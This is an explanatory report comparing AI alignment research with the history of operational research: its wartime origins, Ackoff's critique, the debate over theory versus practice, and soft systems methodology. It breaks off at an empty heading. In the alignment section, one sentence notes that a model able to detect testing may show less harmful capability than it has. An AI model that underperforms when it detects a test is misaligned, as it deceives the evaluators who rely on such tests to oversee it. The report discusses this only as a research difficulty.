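# Formal and sociotechnical approaches to AI alignment, and what operational research's split between mathematics and practice can teach them

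## What is operational research, and why compare AI alignment with it?

Operational research (OR), which Americans call operations research, uses scientific and mathematical analysis to help organisations make decisions, such as how many buses a city should run or how an air force should search for submarines. It began in Britain shortly before the Second World War as practical work by scientists who worked alongside the military staff they advised, and it grew into an academic discipline with a large mathematical literature. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in accordance with acceptable values. In this much younger field, too, some people look for definitions and proofs, while others think the trouble lies in institutions, users and disputed values. This report compares the two fields because OR's mathematicians and practitioners have already had a version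 of this argument, at length and in print.

### Scientists beside the users

By the summer of 1935 British researchers could detect an aircraft by radio at 39 miles. To stop a bomber, somebody still had to turn rough bearings from several stations into a position, pass it on, and steer a fighter to the right place before the information went out of date.

The official history, the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), traces OR to attempts to solve this problem. At Biggin Hill, from 1936, a few RAF officers and one scientific officer, B. G. Dickins, ran experiments for at least eighteen months and developed the interception technique that Fighter Command later adopted. At Bawdsey, the radar research station on the Suffolk coast, a team under E. C. Williams studied how plots travelled from the radar screens to the people who needed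 them. The team also found that RAF operators with six months' daily practice read the equipment better than the scientists did. A. P. Rowe, who ran the station, apparently supplied the name "operational research" around the time of the 1938 air exercises. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, valued the work enough to ask for a permanent section at his headquarters in 1939. Other commands also set up sections, and by the end of March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers doing OR at home and overseas.

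The teams had an odd mix of backgrounds. INFORMS, the American professional society, describes the physicist Patrick Blackett's group, "Blackett's circus", as a mixture of physical scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and biologists. The historian William Thomas, writing in OR/MS Today's *History of OR* (2015), says the wartime groups also included lawyers, actuaries and schoolteachers. Few members did any mathematical modelling. In Thomas's account, they mostly collected evidence and examined it to see whether a tactic was working.

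Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, give an example from the US Eighth Air Force. The statistician Jack Youden proposed that all the aircraft in a formation release their bombs on the lead bombardier's command, instead of each bombardier choosing his own moment. Regulations forbade this, and nobody knew why. Gass and Assad report that the change raised the number of bombs on target by at least 1,000 per cent. Looking back in 1951, Blackett called advanced probability theory "something one has to know about in order to avoid having to use it".

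He was firmer about where the scientists should work, arguing in a 1941 note that they had to be inside the headquarters because their raw material was signals, track charts and combat reports, which secrecy kept from the technical laboratories. He added that numerical thinking would help "to avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". Fighter Command's section provided a small test of his point about location in 1943, when it moved briefly to Garston, near Watford, away from the operations and intelligence branches. The quality of its work soon dropped. The Air Ministry reported this in a history that gives generous credit to its own work (it credits the Biggin Hill technique with winning the Battle of Britain), but it had no reason to invent a failure.

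After the war, Charles Goodeve, a chemist who directed the new British Iron and Steel Research Association, did much to bring OR into civilian life. In 1948 he defined it as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". *From Operational Research Quarterly to Journal of the Operational Research Society*, a history of the field's first journal, records that an OR Club had fifty members in April 1948 and that the journal began two years later as a quarterly, with a first issue of fifteen pages. The nationalised industries took up OR, and the Coal Board had a well-known team called the Field Investigation Group. A typical early paper, from 1953, dealt with unloading iron ore.

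Universities followed. Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland set up the first American degree programme in OR in 1951, according to INFORMS's *Case Western Reserve University (Case Institute of Technology)*, and Britain's first university departments of OR opened in the mid-1960s. By then the subject had changed a good deal. From the mid-1950s, people in the field took up linear programming, inventory theory and queueing theory, none of which, Thomas notes in OR/MS Today, began under the name of OR.

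### A small linear programme

Hard OR takes the problem and the objective as given and solves a mathematical model of them. Linear programming is the standard example. *Operational Research* (Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear programme as having decision variables, linear constraints on those variables, and a linear objective function that "measures the quality of a given solution".

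Take a small factory that makes two products, x units of one and y units of the other. A unit of x earns 30 and a unit of y earns 20. Each unit of x takes two hours on a machine and one hour of labour; each unit of y takes one hour of each. The week has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours in it. The owner's problem is then:

maximise 30x + 20y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100, x + y ≤ 80, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

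The constraints limit the possible plans to a four-sided region. Because the objective and constraints are linear, at least one corner is always among the best plans, so it is enough to check the corners. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 does this by moving along the edges from one corner to the next, normally improving the objective each time. Here it can start at (0, 0), which earns nothing, go to (50, 0), which earns 1,500, and stop at (20, 60), which earns 1,800.

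A short proof shows that no plan does better. Multiplying both constraints by 10 and adding them gives 30x + 20y on the left-hand side, which is the profit, and 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 on the right.

Now suppose making y gives off fumes, and somebody puts the harm to the neighbours at 10 per unit. The constraints stay the same and the objective becomes 30x + 10y.

| Plan (x, y) | Profit: 30x + 20y | Profit less harm: 30x + 10y |
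|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 0) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| (20, 60) | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| (0, 80) | 1,600 | 800 |

The best plan is now x = 50 and y = 0, so the factory stops making the second product. Multiplying the machine constraint by 15 proves this, because it gives 30x + 15y ≤ 1,500, and 30x + 10y cannot be larger than that.

Both answers are correct, because each plan is provably the best for its own objective, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one objective over the other. It can, however, show when the disagreement affects the choice of plan. If the charge for harm is c per unit, the first plan is worth 1,800 − 60c and the second is worth 1,500, so the second is better when c is above 5. An owner who puts the harm at 7 and a neighbour who puts it at 15 would therefore choose the same production plan, while an owner who puts it at 3 would choose the other one. But the analyst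 has to find out from people whether the fumes should count at all and who gets to set the figure.

In *The futures of OR*, a presidential address to Britain's OR Society, Pidd (2001) raised the same worry by asking "improvement for whom?" He noticed that when analysts forget to ask this, they start to treat anyone who rejects their solution as irrational, and implementation becomes a matter of selling it.

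Hard OR is still useful. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the aviation, rail and e-commerce industries could not operate at their current scale without optimisation and large-scale data analysis. They attribute part of this success to the network structure of these industries' problems, which suits the mathematics. It probably also helps that an airline's managers seldom disagree about basic goals, such as having the crew in the same city as the aircraft.

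### What alignment researchers do

Turning "run the factory well" into symbols is an example of formalization, which means replacing an informal idea with definitions exact enough to prove or compute results from. The objective and constraints form a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Alignment researchers who take this approach must formalize a much harder phrase, "act as people intend".

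*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an international research agenda from more than 100 contributors, separates two jobs that are easy to confuse. Specification and validation define the system's purpose, while verification assesses whether the system works as specified. In the factory example, proving that no plan earns more than 1,800 is verification, and knocking on the neighbours' doors is part of validation.

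Researchers disagree about what "alignment" covers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences over what is to be aligned. Some researchers mean a language model's behaviour on the tasks its users set, while others mean the capacity of a future general system to coordinate many tasks in pursuit of a goal. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects to the idea itself, because it assumes that a stable, identifiable set of human intentions or values exists. The definition at the start of this section is a working one and does not answer that objection.

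Formal alignment work is research that mainly produces definitions, theorems, proofs or verified systems. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives an example in which a model estimates the probability that a patient has pneumonia, and a separate rule turns the estimate into a diagnosis. In the paper, "external alignment" holds if the loss function (the score used to train the model) produces a model that, combined with the rule, gives the human the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result according to how the human values each outcome. "Internal alignment" holds if the trained model achieves the best possible score.

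Such a definition lets us calculate how misaligned a system is. In a hypothetical example, a doctor considers a missed pneumonia ten times as bad as a false alarm. The right rule is then to diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds one in eleven, and a system that does so only when the probability reaches one half is misaligned. The factor of ten, like the charge for fumes, comes from a person's judgment.

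In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) address a more general problem. They represent what people want as a collection of specific requirements and ask when a system that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy ones it has not encountered. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when performance on examples carries over to new cases. They work out how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence of alignment across the represented requirements.

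A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. If a system would fail one requirement in a hundred, its chance of passing 300 drawn at random from a pool is about 5 per cent, so passing all 300 is decent evidence that the true failure rate is lower. It is no evidence about requirements that nobody thought to include in the pool.

Empirical alignment work trains, tests and inspects actual models. For example, the Singapore Consensus lists the task of deliberately retraining a model for harm before its developer releases the weights for anyone to download, then measuring what it can do. This requires neither a theorem nor a theory of society. One difficulty is that a model that can detect testing may show less harmful capability than it has, so researchers need tests that still work when this happens.

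Sociotechnical alignment work studies the AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements of their answers. Somebody has to write the guidelines for the people who judge, decide what to do when two of them disagree, and settle which requests the model should refuse. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) treats these as organisational decisions that help determine the values a model reproduces. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) explains why they matter: a system can carry out its operator's intentions faithfully, as the factory's first plan did for its owner, and still reinforce inequality or undermine democratic norms.

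### The comparison

Maurice Kirby's *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* (2007) describes a "crisis of confidence" among OR people in Britain from the 1970s. It arose partly because companies were shrinking or closing their OR groups and partly because of unease about the "mathematization" of academic work. The American pioneer Russell Ackoff announced that the field's future was past. Others developed largely non-mathematical approaches, such as soft systems methodology, for situations where people disagree about what the problem is.

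Alignment research could split in the same way, into rigorous work that nobody uses and practical work with no theory. Theorists could prove stronger and stronger results about pools of requirements that no company has collected, while people who study annotation teams collect cases that nobody can generalise from. The two groups would publish in separate journals and have little respect for each other.

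However, "formal" and "sociotechnical" describe tendencies rather than two distinct camps, and many researchers, including those who mainly run experiments on models, fit neither or both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture our intentions remains an open problem. The Singapore Consensus includes both verification and societal resilience in its agenda.

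In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) narrowed 37,260 computational linguistics abstracts to 281 papers on sociotechnical alignment, which they define as work on the social desirability of AI behaviour. Their sample covers only one discipline, and their definition differs somewhat from the one used here. The papers concentrate on technical aspects and safety constraints, with comparatively little on the values of whole populations. The most common label for a paper's alignment target was "underspecified", though the annotators worked from titles and abstracts, and the full text of some papers may be clearer. Seventy-five of the 281 treat alignment as aggregating people's preferences and optimising a system against them, which is close to what a hard OR analyst would do.

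## Why did operational research face a crisis of relevance, and was the diagnosis right?

In 1978 Russell Ackoff gave two papers at the annual conference of Britain's OR Society, in York. "American Operations Research is dead even though it has yet to be buried," he began, and he feared that British OR was going the same way. Ackoff was an insider. *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (INFORMS, 2009), an obituary by Heiner Müller-Merbach, records that he had helped found the OR department at Case, led the Operations Research Society of America in 1956 and 1957, and co-written one of the field's first textbooks.

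The papers appeared in the society's journal in 1979. Most of what Ackoff said about academic OR holds up well, but his account of when it went wrong and how it affected practitioners is much less convincing.

### Ackoff's argument

In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) based his case on the claim that managers face situations in which many changing problems act on one another, rather than one problem at a time. He called such a situation a mess, and argued that analysts make a "problem" by cutting it out of a mess. According to WIST, a collection of quotations, he wrote in the paper that "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes."

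The most profitable plan for the factory in the previous section was 20 units of x and 60 of y, which used all 80 hours of labour. Suppose the fumes from y also make the workers ill, so that every four units of y cost the factory an hour of labour. Making 60 units of y then leaves only 65 hours, too few for the plan. The production office solves its problem again with 65 hours and gets 35 of x and 30 of y. But that plan produces fewer fumes, so the workers recover, 72.5 hours are available, and the new plan is wrong too. If the office keeps going, its plans settle at 30 of x and 40 of y, with a profit of 1,700.

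A mathematician could fairly object that the analyst should have written the labour constraint as x + 1.25y ≤ 80 from the start, which gives the same answer in one step. Problems that merely interact do call for a bigger model, but a mess is harder because the people in it have their own purposes. The workers may demand masks or higher pay, the neighbours may go to the council, and the owner may decide to drop the second product. Pidd says that messes have many stakeholders whose objectives may conflict, so people make some progress on them without ever solving them.

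Ackoff also charged that OR practitioners looked for problems that fitted their favourite methods and distorted other problems to make them fit. In a passage reprinted in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), he said that for two decades the situations OR faced had determined what it was, but that the available techniques now determined which situations it took on. Ackoff (1986), in *Where do You Intend to Go Now?*, illustrates this with a handyman who wanders around his house with a screwdriver, looking for loose screws. A neighbour persuades him to find out what needs repairing first and then fetch the right tool. He comes back from the basement with the screwdriver and a file, finds a loose nail, files a slot in its head and turns it with the screwdriver.

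Some of the divisions followed the boundaries between university departments. Ackoff thought of disciplines as a filing system for knowledge, useful for libraries and for dividing up work. He saw physics, economics and even OR as different points of view on the same situation, not as separate kinds of problem. By 1979, he wrote, the mix of backgrounds found in the wartime teams had "completely disappeared".

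He also objected to optimisation. The factory's best plan is best only while the figures in the model hold. Pidd recalls a related objection from the economist Herbert Simon, that optimisation assumes perfect knowledge at no cost and preferences that never change. By 1986 Ackoff was urging managers to check whether each decision had the effects they expected and whether their assumptions had held, so that the organisation could learn and adapt.

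Ackoff also listed the pursuit of objectivity among operational research's deficiencies. The factory's analyst could calculate impartially and still leave the neighbours out of the objective. He wanted everyone with a stake in a decision to take part in making it.

Ackoff called the whole approach "predict and prepare". The analyst forecasts the future, and the organisation prepares for it as though it could do nothing to change it. Ackoff believed that successful organisations do change their future, and Pidd reports his view that only extreme bureaucracies, isolated from their surroundings, could survive without doing so.

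Predicting and preparing had suited the years just after the war. In Ackoff's 1986 account, customers then wanted more goods than industry could make, so managers worried about production, where OR's mathematics worked well. By the early 1960s Western industry could make more than it could sell. Managers turned to marketing, and by the end of the decade to acquisitions and new products. These depended on what other people would choose to do, but most OR people kept working on inventories and queues. Responsibility for those problems moved down to lower levels of management, and OR people moved down with it. Ackoff did not object to scheduling and other tactical work, but he did not think it would get OR people into the boardroom.

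He blamed the universities and the professional societies for all this, adding that he had helped to start both. By the mid-1960s, he said, most American OR courses came from academics who had never practised, and the journals and meetings had filled with "abstractions from an imagined reality". Hall and Hess (1978) similarly complained in *OR/MS: Dead or Dying?* of third-generation faculty who cared more about publishable results than practical problems.

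Some parts of the argument could be right even if others are wrong. A reader can accept that managers face messes and still doubt that professors had much to do with a steel company closing its OR group.

### Planning with people

Ackoff's second paper, *Resurrecting the Future of Operational Research*, proposed "design and invent" in place of "predict and prepare". Pidd picks out three features of this kind of planning. Analysts would plan with people rather than for them. They would treat planning as continuous and care less about the finished document. All levels of an organisation would plan at the same time, each taking account of the others. University courses would have to teach how people work in organisations, with mathematics in a supporting role.

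The central exercise was called idealised design. Planners imagine that their organisation was destroyed last night while everything around it stayed the same, then design whatever organisation they would like to have in its place today. The design must use existing technology, be able to survive in its real surroundings, and be able to learn.

Ackoff had already tried working this way in Mantua, a poor Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia near his university. From 1968 his group helped community leaders, who decided for themselves what to plan. According to the INFORMS obituary, a local organisation called the Young Great Society started a newspaper, arranged services for schools and set up a local radio system while gangs were fighting in the streets. The residents had to hide that white people were advising them. An analyst who needed a well-defined objective would have had nothing to do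 there. It is hard to tell how much good the project did. Müller-Merbach thinks the improvement "must have been remarkable", but he admired Ackoff and was guessing.

Sims (1981), in *The Practice of OR*, described trying to follow the proposals with colleagues, paying particular attention to the obstacles. By 2000 Pidd was hearing little of Ackoff's planning method, at least under that name, but he thought the two papers had perhaps cleared the way for soft OR. This includes Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology, a procedure for comparing the situation people are in with several models of what they are trying to do.

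### The end of the boom

Kirby's *Paradigm Change in Operations Research* links the closure of company OR groups to the end of the long post-war boom in the 1970s. On this account, many of the groups would have closed even if OR professors had written only case studies.

The two explanations overlap, since Ackoff also thought that markets had changed and OR had failed to keep up, but they differ on timing. Ackoff says that almost every major American and European corporation had a central OR group in the early 1960s, and that almost all had moved down or disappeared by the late 1970s. He dates the start of the demotion to the 1960s, before the boom ended. If that is right, the end of the boom cannot have started it. But Ackoff doesn't give a count of groups for any year.

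There is better evidence about a later round of closures, in the 1990s. Fildes and Ranyard studied them for the OR Society, and Pidd summarises what they found. Competition and privatisation caused most of the closures outside government, while large OR groups inside government were thriving. Government and other employers presumably hired from much the same universities, so bad teaching does not explain why government kept its analysts and the others let them go. Fildes and Ranyard did find some faults of the sort Ackoff would have expected. Some groups had sold themselves poorly to their own companies, and staff may have had too little training in social and political skills.

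Ackoff adds, almost in passing, that a separate OR group became easier to do without because engineers and people with business degrees had learned OR's techniques. This is strange evidence that OR was irrelevant, because people do not usually copy tools that are no use to them.

The location of the debate is also awkward for Ackoff's argument. Pidd remembers that in the spoken versions Ackoff said clearly that his main target was mathematical OR in American universities. Yet the biggest debate happened in Britain, and Kirby describes the American response as relatively muted. Kirby looks for the reason in a mixture of politics, ideas and economics. British OR people may also have had more contact with practice and so noticed sooner when it was under threat.

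Americans were arguing about the field's relevance too. In 1979 their practitioners' journal, *Interfaces*, was carrying a dispute over whether queueing theory was useful. *The Last Mohicans of OR* called queueing theory a scapegoat and urged readers to debate Ackoff's challenge to the whole field instead. In the same year, *Changing the Future of Operations Research* rightly conjectured that OR might lose its identity and disappear into other fields if it did not change.

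### The defence

Rolfe Tomlinson, who came from the National Coal Board, answered Ackoff at the society's next conference, a year after York. In *Doing Something About the Future* (1980), he granted that the dangers were real but said that the critics had "misread the signs". They had judged OR by its papers and books, but in Britain teams inside companies and government departments did most of the OR and published little of it. Tobin, a practitioner, had told the conference how badly the critics' description fitted his own team, and Tomlinson wished that the many others who could have said the same had done so.

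He then attacked the textbook picture of the job, in which the manager hands over a problem, the analyst goes away and solves it, and the manager, given the solution, "of course, accepts it". In practice both learn things in the meantime, so the solution may no longer fit the problem as the manager now sees it. Successful teams avoided this by working alongside the managers throughout. When Tomlinson described this arrangement to colleagues abroad, he at first thought they were too polite to say they did not believe him, but later decided that they did not understand him.

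Tomlinson was defending his own people, but he also gave figures. In *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis* (1981), he reports that the Coal Board's OR executive reviewed several years of its tasks and could class only 15 per cent as solving a problem. The financial returns still came to more than twice the executive's costs. Most of the other 85 per cent helped managers to understand their situation. Sometimes a manager learned so much while the analyst was building a model that nobody needed the finished model.

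This is close to what Ackoff wanted OR to become. Tomlinson borrowed Ackoff's word "mess", writing that the mess is central to the work and that the model is essential but not central. He accepted Ackoff's first premise but denied that British practitioners had forgotten it.

He also saw value in mathematics that students never go on to use. He suggested that queueing theory may matter most for the understanding it gives of how queues behave. In the simplest model, with one server and random arrival and service times, the average number of people waiting or being served is r/(1 − r), where r is the share of the time that the server is busy. The average is 9 people when the server is busy 90 per cent of the time, and 19 at 95 per cent. Anyone who has worked that out will be careful about removing the last slack from a clinic or a loading bay, even if they never do another queueing calculation.

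Pierre Hansen defended the mathematics more directly in *A short discussion of the OR crisis* (Hansen, 1989). He challenged Ackoff's analysis and concluded that the classical approach, based on mathematical programming, was still valid. The factory's linear programme is a small example of mathematical programming. The works he cites include one on airline crew pairing, the problem of choosing which sequences of flights crews should fly before returning to base.

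A large airline has far too many possible sequences to list. A method called column generation starts with a manageable number and solves the linear programme for those. The solution gives a price for covering each flight, and the analyst uses these prices to search for a new sequence that would lower the total cost. If there is one, the analyst adds it and solves the programme again. When no such sequence exists, the solution is optimal for the full linear programme, even though the analyst never listed most of the possible sequences.

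Ackoff never denied that hard OR does valuable work on tactical problems such as crew pairing, so dynamic pricing is a better counterexample. Pidd uses it to argue that Ackoff was probably wrong to give highly mathematical methods little or no role in strategy. Suppose an airline has one seat left. A tourist will pay 80 for it today, and a business traveller who may turn up later would pay 200. The airline should sell to the tourist if the chance of the business traveller appearing is below 40 per cent. A real system has to make choices like this for a great many seats at once and keep revising the prices as bookings come in.

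Dynamic pricing is a marketing problem that depends on the choices of individual customers. Ackoff had written that most such choices "could not be treated quantitatively". Airlines can set prices without knowing why any particular person wants to fly. They need to know roughly how many people will pay how much, and they have many past bookings to learn from. Their managers also agree that more revenue is better. Dynamic pricing therefore disproves Ackoff's claim about what mathematics can handle, but it does not show whether mathematics can help when people disagree about what they want.

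### The natural drift

Bouyssou (2002), in *Questioning the History of Operational Research in Order to Prepare Its Future*, doubts the usual story OR people tell of heroic wartime beginnings, a golden age in the 1950s and 1960s, and then crisis and decline. *The “OR Crisis”, 25 Years Later* questions whether the crisis existed and attributes the usual diagnosis largely to misunderstandings. In a magazine column from INFORMS (2010), an analyst recalls that Ackoff, who had repeatedly declared OR dead, laughed when the analyst asked how far he would trust a doctor who pronounced the same patient dead three times, at ten-year intervals.

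Corbett and Van Wassenhove (1993) gave a more careful account of the crisis in *The Natural Drift*. They proposed that OR had drifted towards two extremes and that the work in between had failed to keep up, whereas the usual complaint was that there was too much theory and too little practice. They noticed that people complained about the crisis without making clear what they meant by it.

They called the theoretical extreme management science, which aims at new results for the discipline. The practical extreme was management consulting, which solves a client's problem with standard methods. Management engineering, in the middle, deals with practical problems that require adapting existing tools in a fundamentally new way.

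For example, a bus company might need a timetable for its drivers. A consultant runs a standard scheduling package. A management scientist, with no particular bus company in mind, proves that a new algorithm is faster on a certain class of scheduling problems. A management engineer discovers that the package cannot handle the drivers' agreement on meal breaks, works out a formulation that can, and publishes it for others to use. Without the engineer, the scientist may never hear about the meal breaks, or the consultant about the algorithm.

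This differs from Ackoff's diagnosis because Corbett and Van Wassenhove can accept that theory and consulting are both doing well and still say that something has gone wrong. They compared OR with other professions to see how natural such a drift would be. They also read what the *Harvard Business Review* had published for managers about OR, and concluded that "All is not well, but all is not lost either."

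### Three hundred articles

If theory had gradually crowded out practice, older journal issues should contain more applied work than newer ones. Denizel, Usdiken and Tuncalp (2003) tested this in *Drift or Shift?* by drawing 300 articles at random from six major journals, three North American and three European, with 100 articles each from 1958–62, 1978–82 and 1996–2000. Only three of the journals existed in the first period, and each supplied about a third of that sample. For the later periods, more influential journals, as measured by citations, supplied more articles.

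The coders then sorted each article into one of Corbett and Van Wassenhove's three types. They considered whether the study took place in a real organisation, whether it used that organisation's data, whether the problem and the method were standard or new, whether the results applied elsewhere, and whether the article suggested further research. An ordinary research article needed a real setting and real data to count as engineering or consulting. They classed everything else as management science, or theory for short. To check the coding, two of the authors and an outside professor each coded the same 30 articles, and each pair agreed on between 77 and 83 per cent of them.

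The table gives the share of theory by where the first author worked.

| First author based in | 1958–62 | 1978–82 | 1996–2000 | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 76.7% (56 of 73) | 68.5% (50 of 73) | 69.8% (37 of 53) | 71.9% |
| United Kingdom | 20.0% (3 of 15) | 25.0% (3 of 12) | 50.0% (6 of 12) | 30.8% |
| Elsewhere | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (20 of 35) | 67.7% |

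In North America, theory was already dominant around 1960, and its share then fell slightly, by an amount that chance could easily produce. A rough calculation from these figures puts the change between the first and last periods between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 9, so a large rise is unlikely. The middle ground, management engineering, did not shrink in print either. It made up 16.4 per cent of North American articles in the first period, 26.0 per cent in the second and 22.6 per cent in the third. These figures count against the natural drift as a description of the journals, but they are weak evidence about consulting, because consultants have few reasons to publish.

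Earlier counts are consistent with this. Reisman and Kirschnick (1994), in *The devolution of OR/MS*, measured how much space the leading American journals gave to different kinds of work. According to Denizel and colleagues' account of the results, "untested theory" already filled more than half of *Operations Research* and *Management Science* in 1962, and true applications filled 30 per cent. The proportions were much the same in the early 1990s. Yet according to Rothkopf, most of the papers in the 1952 volume of *Operations Research* had dealt with applications. So the shift from applications to theory seems to have taken about ten years and to have ended before the decline Ackoff described was supposed to begin.

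Ackoff noticed this in 1957, when he wrote that American OR was "very largely methods-and-technique oriented". *The Economist* reported the same contrast from that year's international conference in Oxford, where the Americans talked about techniques and large systems while the British described case studies. Five years later Ackoff called for more students and faculty to devote themselves "exclusively" to OR research, warning that the subject would otherwise lose its place in science and become "a mere tool" for management. American universities went on to supply many such researchers.

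The people writing the articles did change. Around 1960, 42.5 per cent of the North American articles had a first author from outside the universities. By the late 1990s, academics outnumbered these authors by more than six to one. In Britain, non-academics wrote 80 per cent of the articles in the earlier period, but they also became a small minority.

In American OR, people in industry and the universities both favoured theory, so professors alone don't explain its prevalence. Around 1960, theory made up 77.4 per cent of articles by North American authors outside the universities, against about 16 per cent for their British counterparts. A difference between North American academics and other authors appears only in the late 1990s, when theory made up 74 per cent of the academics' articles and 43 per cent of the others', though the 43 per cent comes from a handful of papers.

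The British figures need even more caution, because the whole sample contains only 39 British articles. The gap between Britain and North America is far too large to be due to chance, but the apparent rise in theory's share of British articles, from 25 to 50 per cent, depends on three papers. Denizel and colleagues say only that a move towards theory "may be emerging".

There is also a difficulty with the North American result, because the overall balance could have held steady while applied papers left the older journals for *Interfaces*. That journal began in 1971, apparently in part to make room for applied work, and supplied none of the articles in the first period, 9 in the second and 15 in the third. If, as an extreme case, all of these were applied articles by North Americans, then theory made up 50 of the other 64 North American articles in the second period (78 per cent) and 37 of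 the other 38 in the third (97 per cent). The real shares were probably lower. But if applied papers did move in this way, a reader who took only *Operations Research* would have been right to feel that practice was disappearing.

There is some evidence that theory grew relative to applications outside North America. Ormerod and Kiossis found that theory papers took up about eight times as much space as applications in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 1978, and about fourteen times as much in 1994. Denizel and colleagues warn that American authors accounted for more than 40 per cent of that journal in 1994, so the figures are a poor guide to what Europeans wrote.

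The complaints got louder even though the balance of published work had hardly moved. Denizel and colleagues suggest that this was because universities' circumstances had changed. By the 1990s, American universities had financial reasons to please practitioners, and published rankings of business degrees put pressure on the schools to look relevant.

Their "theory" category can also include work that proves useful. Under the coding rules, a paper that tests a new pricing algorithm on made-up data counts as theory, even if an airline adopts the algorithm the following year.

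### What practitioners were doing

Counting articles could not settle the argument between Ackoff and Tomlinson, because it was about work that mostly went unpublished. In 1983 the OR Society set up a Commission on the Future Practice of OR to find out what was happening in practice. The commission, which reported in 1986, ran a survey, structured discussions and larger meetings. It treated as OR whatever practitioners called OR.

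According to Pidd's summary of the findings, practitioners made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, although they often used statistics and other quantitative methods. Their work varied a great deal and kept changing. To succeed, they needed political skill, meaning they had to understand the organisation well enough to get things done in it. They were also anxious to be "scientific". Pidd points out that some of the variety was inevitable if OR is anything its practitioners call OR.

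The finding that practitioners seldom used the techniques is harder to explain away. It supports Ackoff's complaint that what universities taught had little to do with what practitioners needed. But it weakens his charge that practitioners distorted problems to fit their favourite techniques, because people who seldom use the techniques cannot be doing much of that. The survey covered British practitioners describing their own work, and few people would admit to distorting problems in this way. Still, the result fits what Tomlinson had said about the Coal Board.

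The criticism may also apply less to British universities than to American ones. Pidd says that most graduate programmes in Britain aimed mainly to train practitioners, worked closely with people in the field and sent students to do projects in organisations. He had taught on such a programme for many years, so he is not neutral, but the low share of theory in British articles supports his account.

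The commission also described three possible futures. In the first, absorption, OR people would move into marketing, finance or logistics and take those departments' job titles. Many central OR groups would disappear, but the work would continue. In the second, stability, OR would claim certain topics as its own, perhaps decision support on the new personal computers. In the third, continuing change, OR groups would survive by finding new things to do. The commission thought the third future most likely, and expected the balance between in-house groups and outside consultants to stay about the same.

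That expectation did not last long. Within a few years, privatisation had broken up the large OR groups in coal, steel and energy, including Tomlinson's old employer, and private companies were shrinking their head offices. Some analysts moved to other departments or consultancies, and others lost their jobs. In 2000, Pidd thought that absorption came closest to what had happened.

By then OR graduates were in demand outside government, but few took jobs with OR in the title. They were hired as business modellers, marketing analysts or credit analysts. The OR Society had about 3,000 members and had not grown significantly in 20 years, although demand for the skills seemed to have risen. A company that closes its OR group and then hires OR graduates as credit analysts still finds their skills relevant. It is harder to tell how many companies closed the group and hired nobody, because the number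 of OR groups falls whether the work continues under another name or stops.

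## How does soft systems methodology work, and what are its weaknesses?

In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that most public policy problems are "wicked". Mingers (2008) notes in *Reaching the Problems that Traditional OR/MS Methods Cannot Reach* that people in OR had already met Rittel's term in a 1967 editorial by the philosopher C. West Churchman.

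Rittel and Webber called the opposite of a wicked problem "tame". A chess puzzle is tame because the player can state it exactly and knows when it is solved. Nobody can state a wicked problem without taking a side. Describing poverty as a lack of income already favours cash payments, for example, while describing it as a lack of education favours schools. Planners never finish solving a wicked problem, so they stop when the money or time runs out. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. Planners also can't test a solution and then undo its effects. If a motorway turns out badly, the city can't restore the houses it demolished to build it.

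Ackoff used "mess" to stress how problems affect one another, whereas a single problem can be wicked. A better labour constraint could allow for the factory's sick workers, but no constraint will settle whether the factory should concern itself with its neighbours' air. Real situations tend to be both messy and wicked, and OR people often use the two words interchangeably.

### Lancaster and Concorde

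Peter Checkland (1930–2026), a chemist, spent fifteen years in industry as a manager at ICI before joining Lancaster University's new department of systems engineering at the end of the 1960s. Its founder, Gwilym Jenkins, didn't want anyone to dismiss the department as "academic", so its members did action research. They went into organisations, helped to change something, revised their ideas based on what happened, and took the revised ideas to the next client. Jenkins expected them to build up knowledge about production systems, purchasing systems and so on, which engineers could use to design better systems.

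Systems engineers began by asking what the system was and what its objectives were. In *Soft Systems Methodology* (2000), Checkland recalls that managers often had a problem because they could not answer these questions. His example is Europe's Common Agricultural Policy, which had three equally important aims: to raise farm productivity, protect farm jobs and serve consumers. Progress towards any one of them set back the others.

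The Lancaster group took some time to see how much they were assuming. A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked them how to improve the Concorde project, and Checkland and a colleague modelled "a system to carry out the project". It did not occur to them that Concorde could be anything but an engineering project. But Britain and France had signed the agreement while Britain was trying to join the Common Market, and President de Gaulle treated the aircraft as a test of British sincerity. An analyst could just as well have modelled Concorde as a piece of diplomacy, or as a way to keep a European precision engineering industry alive. A late and expensive aircraft that fails as an engineering project might still be good value for either of those purposes.

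Checkland eventually concluded that the main difference between hard and soft systems thinking is what people use the word "system" for. Hard thinkers use it for things in the world, which an engineer can repair if they work badly, while soft thinkers use it for the organised process by which people inquire into a confusing world. Many writers say instead that hard methods suit technical problems and soft methods suit human ones, which Checkland thought was true but secondary.

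### From a picture to a decision

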